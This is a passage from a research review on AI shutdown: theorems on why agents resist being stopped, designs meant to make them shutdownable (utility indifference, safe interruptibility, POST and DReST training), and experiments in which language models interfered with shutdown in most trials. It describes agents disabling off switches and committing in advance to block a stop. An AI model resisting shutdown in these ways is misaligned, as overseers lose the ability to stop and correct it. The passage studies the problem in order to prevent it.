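Heitzig and Potham also prove a result about an agent with two off switches, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The agent can enable or disable each switch. Its objective is a person's long-term power, measured in bits, where one bit is a reliable choice between two outcomes. The agent's help adds to this power, and so does each enabled switch, because the person can choose whether to use it.

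The proof assumes one person and a robot that fully maximises its objective, although Heitzig and Potham recommend a design that maximises only softly. It also sets the robot's uncertainty-aversion parameter to 1. In each step, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q, where p + q is below 1. The robot disables the destroy button for most values of these probabilities and the other parameters. It leaves the pause button enabled unless p, q or the value of its help is too large.

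In the numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot discounts each step by 1%. A working pause button adds one bit in every step, but the person loses ten bits in each step when the robot is paused. The robot therefore accepts the button if the person uses it in less than about one step in 11. If the robot is destroyed, the person loses ten bits in every later step, and at this discount rate all future steps together carry as much weight as about 100 undiscounted steps. The robot therefore leaves the destroy button enabled only if the chance of destruction is below roughly 0.1% per step. A lower discount rate reduces that limit but barely changes the limit for pauses.

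There are two exceptions. If the person hardly ever presses either button, the robot leaves both enabled. If the person pauses the robot nearly all the time, it disables both, unless its help is worth less than one bit.

The proof mistakenly values power by raising the number of bits to a negative exponent, whereas the paper's objective is exponential in bits. Using the exponential form with the same parameters lowers the limit for pauses from about 9% of steps to about 0.1%, and the limit for destruction to a few in a million. The robot still tolerates pauses far more readily than destruction, but it would disable the pause button if a person used it even once every few hundred steps.

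The robot has no task to finish, so the result doesn't show that an agent rewarded for finishing a task would accept a pause. It supports the simpler point that a temporary loss of the agent's work matters much less than a permanent one, whether the work serves a task or a person. The result also depends on the robot treating button presses as random, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled informed presses. If a person pressed the destroy button only when the robot was doing harm, the robot would have a reason to leave that button enabled too. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a chance that the robot becomes corrupted, but they don't work out what it would then do with the buttons.

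## What the shutdown theorems say about patience and time horizon

The best-known theorems about shutdown have no variable for task difficulty, and none of them shows that longer tasks make agents resist shutdown more. They do include patience, either as the discount factor γ or as the trades an agent will make between earlier and later gains. Patience is a property of the agent, separate from the length of its task, so a very patient agent may have a very short task.

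### When resisting is free

Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying changes only the chance of a press and uses no resources. The paper's First Theorem covers agents that think at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences, prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, and don't mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers that the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers a press.

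With the base numbers, removing the risk of interruption is worth 0.2 for a six-minute task and 38 for a 50-hour one. The First Theorem predicts the same behaviour in both cases because its prediction doesn't depend on the strength of the preference. A task's length can affect how much an agent resists interruption only if resisting has some downside for the agent.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It adds a condition called Completeness, under which an agent that prefers neither of two outcomes is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length, so it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of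 the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

The theorem involves the length of a run but doesn't determine which length the agent prefers. An agent that counts only facts would prefer the longer run in 15 pairs and the shorter run in another 15. In practice, it would rarely expect to end up with fewer facts by running longer, so it would probably have reason to prevent shutdown far more often than to cause it.

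### When resisting has a cost

Tampering with a button usually takes time or effort, and the Third Theorem deals with this case. Thornley represents how well the agent does at each step with a number, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ is a run in which it finds six facts, then two, and then shuts down. The theorem has five conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
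- Pareto Indifference: the agent is indifferent between two runs that have the same numbers at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- Completeness, as before.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Patience: the agent would give up an amount e at an earlier step to gain ke at a later one, and wouldn't give up le at the later step to gain e at the earlier one.

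Suppose the agent gets i at the earlier step and j at the later one. Four runs matter for the proof (leaving out the steps before, between and after, which don't affect the argument):

X⁺ = ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩

X = ⟨i, j⟩

X⁻ = ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

Stop = ⟨i, shutdown⟩

Patience says that the agent prefers X⁺ to X, and X to X⁻. The proof then takes four steps.

1. By Completeness, the agent prefers X to Stop, prefers Stop to X, or is indifferent between them.
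2. If it prefers X to Stop, then by Transitivity it also prefers X⁺ to Stop. It would give up e at the earlier step to prevent the shutdown.
3. If it prefers Stop to X, then it also prefers Stop to X⁻. It would pass up an extra e at the earlier step to cause the shutdown.
4. If it is indifferent between X and Stop, both conclusions follow.

The theorem shows that patient agents will give something up to influence the button, but not necessarily to keep running. In an earlier example, an agent that must finish a job that will lose it 10 would give something up to be stopped. A more patient agent accepts a smaller k or l, so it will give up more now for the same later benefit.

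In Thornley's example, a useful agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 facts now, and it doesn't care about an extra step in which it discovers nothing before shutting down. The agent therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which it considers as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it would forgo 50 facts now to delay its shutdown by one step.

The agent doesn't need much patience to make this trade. If it discounts each step by a factor γ, it makes the trade whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. If the 101 facts came 50 steps later instead of one, γ would have to be above 0.986.

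The amount e in the theorem depends on how the agent trades off one step against another, not on how much work remains. To account for task length, we can also assume that the agent will find ten facts in every remaining step, but will certainly shut down before the next step unless it acts now to prevent this. With N steps left, it would give up at most 10(γ + γ² + … + γᴺ) facts now to avoid the shutdown.

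| Discount factor γ | 5 steps left | 50 steps left | Task never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 391 | 990 |
| 1 | 50 | 500 | no limit |

An agent would make large sacrifices only if it were patient and its task were long. Even a perfectly patient agent would give up only a limited amount for a task that ends, as in Saklakov's model. An agent with a γ of 0.5 would give up no more than ten facts, even for a task that never ends.

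Thornley argues that patience makes agents more useful, so developers face a trade-off between an agent's usefulness and their ability to shut it down. Judging by the table, this trade-off is mild when a patient agent's goal ends soon.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The paper represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and whose reward it receives forever.

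The shutdown theorems concern all the ways of shuffling a given assignment of rewards to states. For an agent that maximises its average reward over endless time, at least as many of the shuffled assignments favour ending up somewhere other than the terminal state as favour ending up in it, provided there is at least one other state in which the agent can stay.

Suppose an agent can either shut down immediately or enter a hall and then stay forever in one of three rooms. Each state's reward is a random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so shutting down is the best choice half the time. If γ is close to 1, only the final state matters, and shutdown is the best of the four final states only a quarter of the time. In between, the chance that shutdown is best is 0.5 − 0.25γ.

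Turner and colleagues' main result about terminal states applies at γ = 1. They define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals, and show that if an action gives the agent strictly more power at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether the same holds for the share of goals that favour survival. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument beyond optimal agents to many kinds of decision-making that a change of goal can redirect.

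The rewards in this model never run out, so it poorly fits a job that ends. A one-time completion reward of 100 adds nothing to an average over endless time, so an agent that cared only about that average would be indifferent between finishing the job and being stopped. Shuffling the rewards can also move the 100 to a state where the agent can stay and collect it at every step. The job then has no end, so many of the goals counted as favouring survival may be endless ones.

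### Goals that fit the training

Training makes some goals more likely than others, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Several goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

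In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent reaches a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Training puts no limits on the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping two of those rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose shutdown is best under some goal. Let a be the reward of the shutdown state, which the agent receives once, and b the reward of another state, which it can keep revisiting. Let w be the discounted number of visits it can make to that other state, and suppose w is greater than 1. Since shutdown is best, a ≥ wb, so a is greater than b (rewards can't be negative). If we swap the two rewards, carrying on yields at least wa and shutting down yields only b, so carrying on is better. With n such states, each goal under which shutdown is best has n different counterparts under which it isn't, so avoiding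 shutdown is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals.

The more patient the agent, the more states count towards n. Suppose the agent can stay in any room in a row of 1,000, each one step further away than the last. With a γ of 0.5, only the nearest room has a w above 1 and so counts, which means at least half of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With a γ of 0.9, 22 rooms count and the share is at least 96%. With a γ of 0.99, 459 rooms count and the share is at least 99.8%.

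An agent can have a high γ per step and still be impatient in real time. Suppose an agent discounts at a rate of 1 per hour, so that a reward loses nearly two thirds of its value with each hour of delay. If the agent acts every ten seconds, its γ is still 0.997 per step.

The length of the task affects the result through w. If each state could reward the agent only once, w could never exceed 1, and the swap would prove nothing however patient the agent was. The agent might still want to continue so that it could collect several one-off rewards, but that would depend on its particular goal. Krakovna and Kramar want future work to relax several assumptions, including that γ is high, that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training.

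*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) does include a length of time, the expected number of steps before an agent reaches a safe shutdown state. Suppose that in one setting every policy within ε of the best reaches such a state in fewer than N expected steps. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than N + 1, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but that it can leave. The result concerns whether good behaviour carries over between settings, not whether a larger N makes agents resist shutdown. Gunter and colleagues also mention that a high discount rate can encourage an agent to shut down.

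### Patient agents with short tasks

A perfectly patient agent whose only reward comes from a ten-step job has no reward left to lose once it finishes, so its patience no longer gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

When a task is short, resisting shutdown can also be a waste of time. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve itself or hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery. It also has no reason to disable an off switch first if doing so would take a long time and an interruption during the errand is unlikely.

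But a task that sounds bounded may not give the agent a bounded goal. Turner and colleagues recall a scenario from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet into computers. The task ends once the agent finds a proof, but it sets no limit on the time or resources the agent may use.

An agent may also keep wanting more certainty that it has finished. Gunter and colleagues note that a language-model agent may reason that continuing to run is the best way to make sure it completes its task. Suppose an agent values the finished job at 100, is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and could fix any error it found. If it is stopped, it loses at most 1 in expected value. If each further check halves its remaining doubt, the most it can expect to lose falls to 0.5, then 0.25, but never reaches zero.

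The First Theorem applies to this agent, however many checks it has made, if resisting shutdown loses it no utility, but the agent has no reason to resist if doing so loses it even 1 unit. The desire for certainty is therefore a problem mainly when resisting loses the agent almost nothing or when the agent values success enormously, since removing 1% of doubt about a success valued at a million gains it 10,000.

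Some goals have no end, even though the work itself is short. An agent that has to back up a file finishes within minutes, but one that has to make sure the backup always exists has a reason to keep running so it can protect the backup.

### When someone asks the agent to stop

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He adds a stage to the model in which a person may request a shutdown. The request can change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs, since people who ask an agent to stop often have a reason. It can also affect the choice directly, because an agent that cares about people's wishes isn't indifferent between honouring a request and defying it, which violates Thornley's condition that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

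A stop request can change an agent's beliefs about harm, but whether that change is enough to make it stop depends on how much work is left. Suppose an agent on the usual 50-hour job thinks there is a 1% chance that carrying on will do harm, a loss of 500 measured by its own goal. Overseers ask for a stop in 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. Before any request, the expected harm is 5, and the agent carries on. After a request, the chance of harm rises to 8.3% and the expected harm to 41.7. At the start of the job, the agent would lose only 22.3 by stopping, so it accepts the request, but at hour 40 it would lose 74.1, so it would rather carry on.

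Thornley's theorem still holds in a limited form despite this objection, because it applies to whatever the agent prefers after hearing the request. An agent that has changed its mind prefers shutdown and would try to cause it. Thornley counts that as a failure, but Thorstad doesn't, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging a shutdown when carrying on would be disastrous. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to care only about finishing their jobs, and so to ignore such requests, needs to justify that expectation.

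Thornley also responds to the suggestion that agents might simply dislike tampering. He doubts that developers could be confident that this aversion is general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block a shutdown button might still mislead the person who presses it, build a decoy button, or enlist another agent. The aversion might also prove too weak if the agent later meets an opportunity larger than any in training.

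An aversion to securing protection from interruption may be strong enough for short tasks but too weak for longer ones. Suppose developers train an agent on jobs of up to eight hours, and it acquires an aversion that outweighs any gain below 15. With the base numbers, protection is never worth more than 14 in those jobs, so the agent never secures it. On a 50-hour job, protection is worth 38, which outweighs the aversion. Testing the agent with stop orders shortly before the end of a job would reveal this weakness even in a short job, because the agent would lose nearly the whole reward of 100 by stopping.

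Thorstad replies that imperfect obedience is far from catastrophe, giving the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but "will not eat me". That is a fair answer to arguments about catastrophe, but it doesn't help with ordinary long jobs, where the question is whether the agent stops every time it is told to.

### Do most goals tell us about actual agents?

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He imagines someone finding an unattended albino snake. A decent person would walk away, even if they had never been in this situation before and could steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it. Adding more bad options would hardly change the chance that they walk away. Thorstad argues that agents likewise learn general features such as theft and danger, so their training constrains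 what they do in new situations.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumption as a simplification, and their result holds without exact equality. If training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most ten times as likely as any of its swapped counterparts, goals that avoid shutdown have a total probability of at least n/(n + 10), which is 69% for the 22 rooms and 98% for the 459. But this helps only if the factor stays at ten as n grows. If Thorstad is right that the number of alternatives hardly matters, the factor would grow with n, and we could infer little from the count.

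Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to Turner and colleagues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example with three rooms, replacing shutdown with nine such states would make Dreamland the best destination for 75% of random goals when γ is near 1, compared with 25% for shutdown. If the number of states is a reliable guide to what agents do, developers can solve the problem by adding harmless states. But the number is not a reliable guide if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown.

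This seems to be a serious problem for any precise share of goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the goals they count aren't equally likely in practice. They add that it may still be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward power-seeking. The CoinRun agent supports the narrower claim that training can leave an agent with a goal its designers didn't intend. Thorstad accepts that agents may encounter too few shutdown requests in training and that more would help.

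Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and asks which options the agent would be more likely to choose than if it picked among them at random. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires unchanged, or allow more choices later, but no bias towards survival as such. Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. Similarly, an agent may benefit from being impossible to stop but have no good reason to try to become so.

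The bias towards later choices may still amount to a bias towards survival in many jobs. Suppose an agent can stop now or carry on and then choose among nine plans, and each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it most prefers. Any single plan has a 50% chance of being better than stopping, but carrying on is the best first move 90% of the time. With one yes-or-no decision ahead, carrying on is best 67% of the time, and with five it is best 97% of the time. The effect grows with the number of real choices left rather than with hours, so it might be very small in a 50-hour job that follows a fixed procedure.

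Even if most goals favor carrying on, that doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice to do so. Carrying on might be best for 97% of goals but only slightly better than stopping for most of them. A small disadvantage to resisting interruption would then be enough to change the agent's choice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options, so a general tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Predictions based on that tendency are more likely to hold for agents with a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which an ordinary 50-hour job doesn't offer.

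## Designs meant to make task length irrelevant

With the base numbers, an ordinary agent would give up 9.1 to remove the risk of interruption from a five-hour job, and 38.3 to remove it from a fifty-hour one. Researchers have proposed several designs that would stop this amount from growing with the length of the job, or reduce it to zero. Most of them make the agent ignore some fact about interruptions, which can make the agent worse at long jobs.

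### Paying the agent when it is stopped

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. It adds a number to the agent's goal that gives a stopped agent exactly the value it would have expected from carrying on. In this report's notation, S equals V, so the loss from being stopped is zero whether five hours remain or 50. The agent also has no reason to give up anything to remove the risk, because it already values the 50-hour job at 60.7, as if there were no risk.

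This works only if the payment is exact. If it falls short by a share x, each stop costs the agent xV instead of V, which has the same effect as unpaid stops at a rate of xλ:

price = R · e^(−rT) · (1 − e^(−xλT)).

If the compensation is 5% too low, the agent loses 0.5 if it is stopped during the five-hour job and 3.0 if it is stopped during the 50-hour one. Both losses are small, but they again depend on the job's length. If the compensation is 5% too high, the agent gains from being stopped and has a reason to cause it.

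Carey found another weakness in an example where the compensating reward equals what the agent expects to get once it reaches a situation where the human can press the button. An agent that can avoid that situation will do so for any gain, however trivial, such as reusing the button's hardware. This incentive can be just as strong in a short task. Basing the reward on what the agent would get by avoiding the button removes the incentive, but then the agent is exactly indifferent and its choice is often undefined. If the human breaks the ties, the agent has to defer whenever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

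Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Thornley adds in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that the agent will make long-term investments even when it will probably be stopped before they produce returns. For example, it would value a five-hour job with a reward of 50 at 47.6 and a 50-hour job with a reward of 100 at 60.7, so it would choose the longer job. If stops actually come once every 50 hours and unfinished work is useless, the shorter job is worth 43.0 to its users and the longer one 22.3.

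### Learning rules that leave interruptions out

Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility (2016) concerns what an agent learns when people interrupt it during training. With some learning rules, but not others, the agent learns to avoid the places where it is interrupted.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. SARSA, a similar rule, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose a route leads to an action worth 90, but half the time the overseer makes the agent wait, which is worth 10. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning still values this route at 90, while SARSA values it at 50. If another route is worth 70 and avoids the overseer, only the SARSA agent takes it. Orseau and Armstrong's modified SARSA removes this incentive to avoid the overseer by using the action the agent would have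 chosen if left alone.

The result holds only if the interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions without changing how the world responds to them. The agent must also get enough uninterrupted experience to try every action in every situation, which is harder in long jobs. If each interruption in training sends the agent back to the start, it rarely reaches the end of a 200-hour job. It still doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it learns the last part of the job very slowly unless the overseer saves its progress.

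Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are not safely interruptible. They strengthen whatever actions came before a high reward. If avoiding stops loses no reward and always works, runs that avoid them earn more on average, by the amount the risk of being stopped would otherwise take away. The training signal is therefore about four times as strong for the 50-hour job as for the five-hour one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test by Jan Leike and colleagues in a small simulated world. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, allowed interruptions, while the policy-gradient method A2C learned to resist them. The 2024 paper adds that even a safely interruptible rule only ensures that training never rewards avoidance. The agent could still generalise wrongly and resist interruption once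 it is in use.

### Impatience and time limits

Raising the agent's discount rate from 0.01 to 0.1 per hour lowers the amount it would give up to avoid interruption to 5.8 for the five-hour job and 0.4 for the 50-hour one. This amount never exceeds 6.7, whatever the job's length. But the agent would abandon a 50-hour job worth 100 for a five-hour job worth 2. It would still lose 89 if the overseer stopped it an hour before the end, so impatience does little to weaken its reason to resist a late stop order.

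In 2022, David Dalrymple proposed a time limit, under which the agent's goal counts only what happens before a deadline and the agent prefers to shut down afterward. For example, if an agent receives a reward of 1 per hour for monitoring a server, its incentive to avoid interruption without a limit is 0.6 for eight hours of monitoring and 24.8 for 80. With an eight-hour limit, the incentive stays at 0.6 however long the server needs monitoring. But an agent rewarded only on completion has no reason to start a job that ends after the deadline.

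Developers could split an 80-hour job into ten eight-hour shifts and save the work after each. If they also divide the reward of 100 equally, protection is worth 1.4 at the start of a shift, compared with 35.9 for the undivided job. But somebody has to judge each shift's work, and the agent has no reason to do anything that helps only later shifts, such as tidying code. Thornley and colleagues think that a time limit would help, but that there may be no limit both long enough to keep an agent capable and short enough to be safe.

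### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own proposal leaves the agent free to care about long jobs, but removes its preference about how long it runs. He calls a complete possible run of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, has two conditions:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
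- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST agent that likes paperclips always prefers a long run with 200 paperclips to an equally long run with two, but it chooses at random between either of those and a short run with one paperclip. This makes its preferences incomplete, so Thornley's theorems about shutdown, which assume Completeness, don't rule out the design.

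Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist a stop. A competent agent in the real world never treats any length as impossible, so resisting only makes some lengths more likely and others less so. He compares this to an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

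Thornley proves that an agent is neutral if it satisfies POST, this principle, and some other conditions he expects competent agents to meet. A neutral agent always chooses one option over another if it is at least as good at every possible length and better at some length, however the two options affect the chance of each length. In his example, the agent can make one paperclip now or spend the time resisting shutdown. If it survives to a second step, it makes two more.

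| Choice | Total if stopped after one step | Total if stopped after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent allows the shutdown because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. If surviving instead means ten more steps of two paperclips each, the ordinary agent's gain from resisting rises from 0.6 to 15. The neutral agent still allows the shutdown, because it now compares 1 with 0 and 21 with 20. By the same reasoning, the neutral agent would give up nothing to protect a job, whether the job takes five hours or 50.

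The argument requires that resisting a stop make the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resisting uses time, energy or computing power. An agent may still block a stop by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests giving overseers several ways to stop the agent.

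### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays many rounds in the same environment without being able to tell which round it is in. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

β^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at the chosen length, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and a β of 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it again and 1.11 times for switching. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in that time.

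Two scores measure success. If L is the length of the run and C the value of the coins collected,

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l).

Neutrality measures, in bits, how randomly the agent chooses a length. Usefulness is the average share of coins that it collects out of those available at the length it chose. The paper proves that any policy with the highest expected DReST reward has the highest possible score on both.

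Thorstad uses a grid in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent that always presses the button has a Neutrality of 0. An agent that presses it half the time has a Neutrality of −(0.5 · log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 · log₂ 0.5), or 1 bit, the maximum for two lengths. If this agent can collect one coin in the short run and two in the long one, each worth 1, and always does, its Usefulness is 0.5 · (1/1) + 0.5 · (2/2), or 1.

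### What the training has achieved

Thornley and colleagues' main experiment used a grid where runs lasted four or eight steps. Ten agents with ordinary rewards nearly always chose the long run, averaging 0.20 on Neutrality and 0.94 on Usefulness. Ten DReST agents averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness.

Dividing by m prevents a longer run from earning more just because it offers more coins, but developers may not know m for a real task. The researchers therefore removed the division and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 means the agent chooses one of the lengths only 11% of the time, so a tenfold difference in reward can skew the choice considerably. A lower β would make the method tolerate larger differences.

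In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and tested them on grids not used in training. With PPO, a common policy-gradient method, DReST raised Neutrality from 0 to 0.75 and Usefulness from 0.67 to 0.74. Results with A2C were similar. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained four language models on written questions about when to shut down and how good a piece of work to deliver. In October 2026 they replaced their first language-model results, which partly reflected the order of the answer options. In the new experiments, DReST models scored 0.65 to 0.88 on Neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training, and all scored at least 0.99 on Usefulness.

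A harder test measured whether the models would sacrifice quality to run longer, a trade-off their training had not covered. In one question, a model is writing a legal brief that would score 3 if the model is shut down early (a 65% chance) and 9 if it is shut down later (35%). It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the brief would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a later one. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, yet a neutral agent would never write it. The table gives the share of answers that chose to influence the shutdown, and lists separately the results of a follow-up test in which doing so raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

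| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction. More randomness alone can't explain the results for Qwen and Granite, because it would have pulled their shares towards 50%, not below it. But in the main test, all four models still paid to influence the shutdown in about two thirds of answers or more. The training had a larger effect when the gain was small, whereas a neutral agent would ignore the size of the gain. Longer tasks often offer larger gains, so this training would probably work less well where the incentive is strongest. The models also only answered questions about long tasks and didn't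 carry them out.

### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents turn down benefits that can grow without limit. In his grid, an agent that always presses the button collects two coins, while the neutral agent averages 1.5. If the longer run offered 20 coins, the averages would be 20 and 10.5, yet the neutral agent's Usefulness would still be 1. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and so ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

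Thornley replies that a neutral agent can still work towards distant rewards. Under some further conditions, it chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X, l) > Σ u(Y, l),

where u(X, l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. Suppose one investment pays $1 now and another pays $3 a step later, and the agent may be stopped in between. The first is worth 1 at either length, a total of 2. The second is worth 0 if the agent is stopped early and 3 if it isn't, so the agent chooses the second.

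Developers can also give some lengths more weight than others. The agent then acts as if each length had a probability it could not change. With weights that match a stop every 50 hours, it would value the two jobs from the utility-indifference example at 43.0 and 22.3, and choose the five-hour job, as its users would want.

This answers the worry that neutral agents can't do long jobs, but they might still fail to secure the time to finish them. Suppose a job yields 100 if the agent gets an extension and nothing otherwise. Asking reduces the payoff by 1 but raises the chance of an extension from 10% to 90%. The expected payoff would rise from 10 to 89, but a neutral agent doesn't ask, because asking would leave it worse off by 1 whether or not it got the extension. If the job yielded 1,000, not asking would reduce the user's expected payoff by 799. Users could avoid this loss by setting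 the length of the run themselves, or developers could train the agent to value making authorised requests. The objection is therefore strongest when only the agent knows how much time the job needs.

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance that it is shut down before earning the $100 from 1% to 99%. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals because stealing pays $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. This choice loses more when the remaining work is more valuable. Thornley answers that overseers can stop the agent and retrain it to care about the law, since it won't resist.

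In one special case, a longer task gives a neutral agent more reason to interfere with shutdown. The agent cares about its average result at each run length, so it can gain by arranging in advance for good runs to last longer. Thornley describes an agent that will learn from a coin toss whether its next step can earn $3 or nothing. If the news is good, people will probably shut it down before that step. The agent can raise its average result in long runs from $2.50 to $3.33 by first building a robot that blocks the shutdown only after good news. Its average in short runs stays the same. If good news meant ten such steps instead of one, the robot would raise the average in long runs from $7.00 to $15.33, so the agent would pay about ten times as much for it.

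Thornley expects such resistance to be rare, because the agent has to commit to it before learning the relevant information. Once the agent has that information, resisting would make it worse off at every possible run length, so it would allow itself to be stopped. But a long job gives an agent more chances to make such a commitment, for example by scheduling a script that renews its server only if the early results look good.

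## Experiments on whether models resist being stopped

Most shutdown experiments look at what a model does after a stop has arrived or been announced, so they are relevant to what an agent loses from a stop, not to what it would give up to remove the risk of one. At that point, even a short, easy task can give an agent a strong incentive to resist. With ten minutes left and the base numbers, an agent would give up only 0.3 to rule out interruptions but would lose 99.5 from an immediate stop.

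### A stop in the middle of a maths test

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen language models a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems. The experiments included more than 100,000 trials.

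Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

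Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, and it probably explains why the highest rate of resistance they found despite an explicit instruction was 97%, well above Grok 4's 72%.

They single out the strength, clarity and placement of the instruction as influences, but not task length, task difficulty or when the stop came. So we can't tell from the rates whether a model resists more when it has more work left or more to lose.

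### A stop after the work was done

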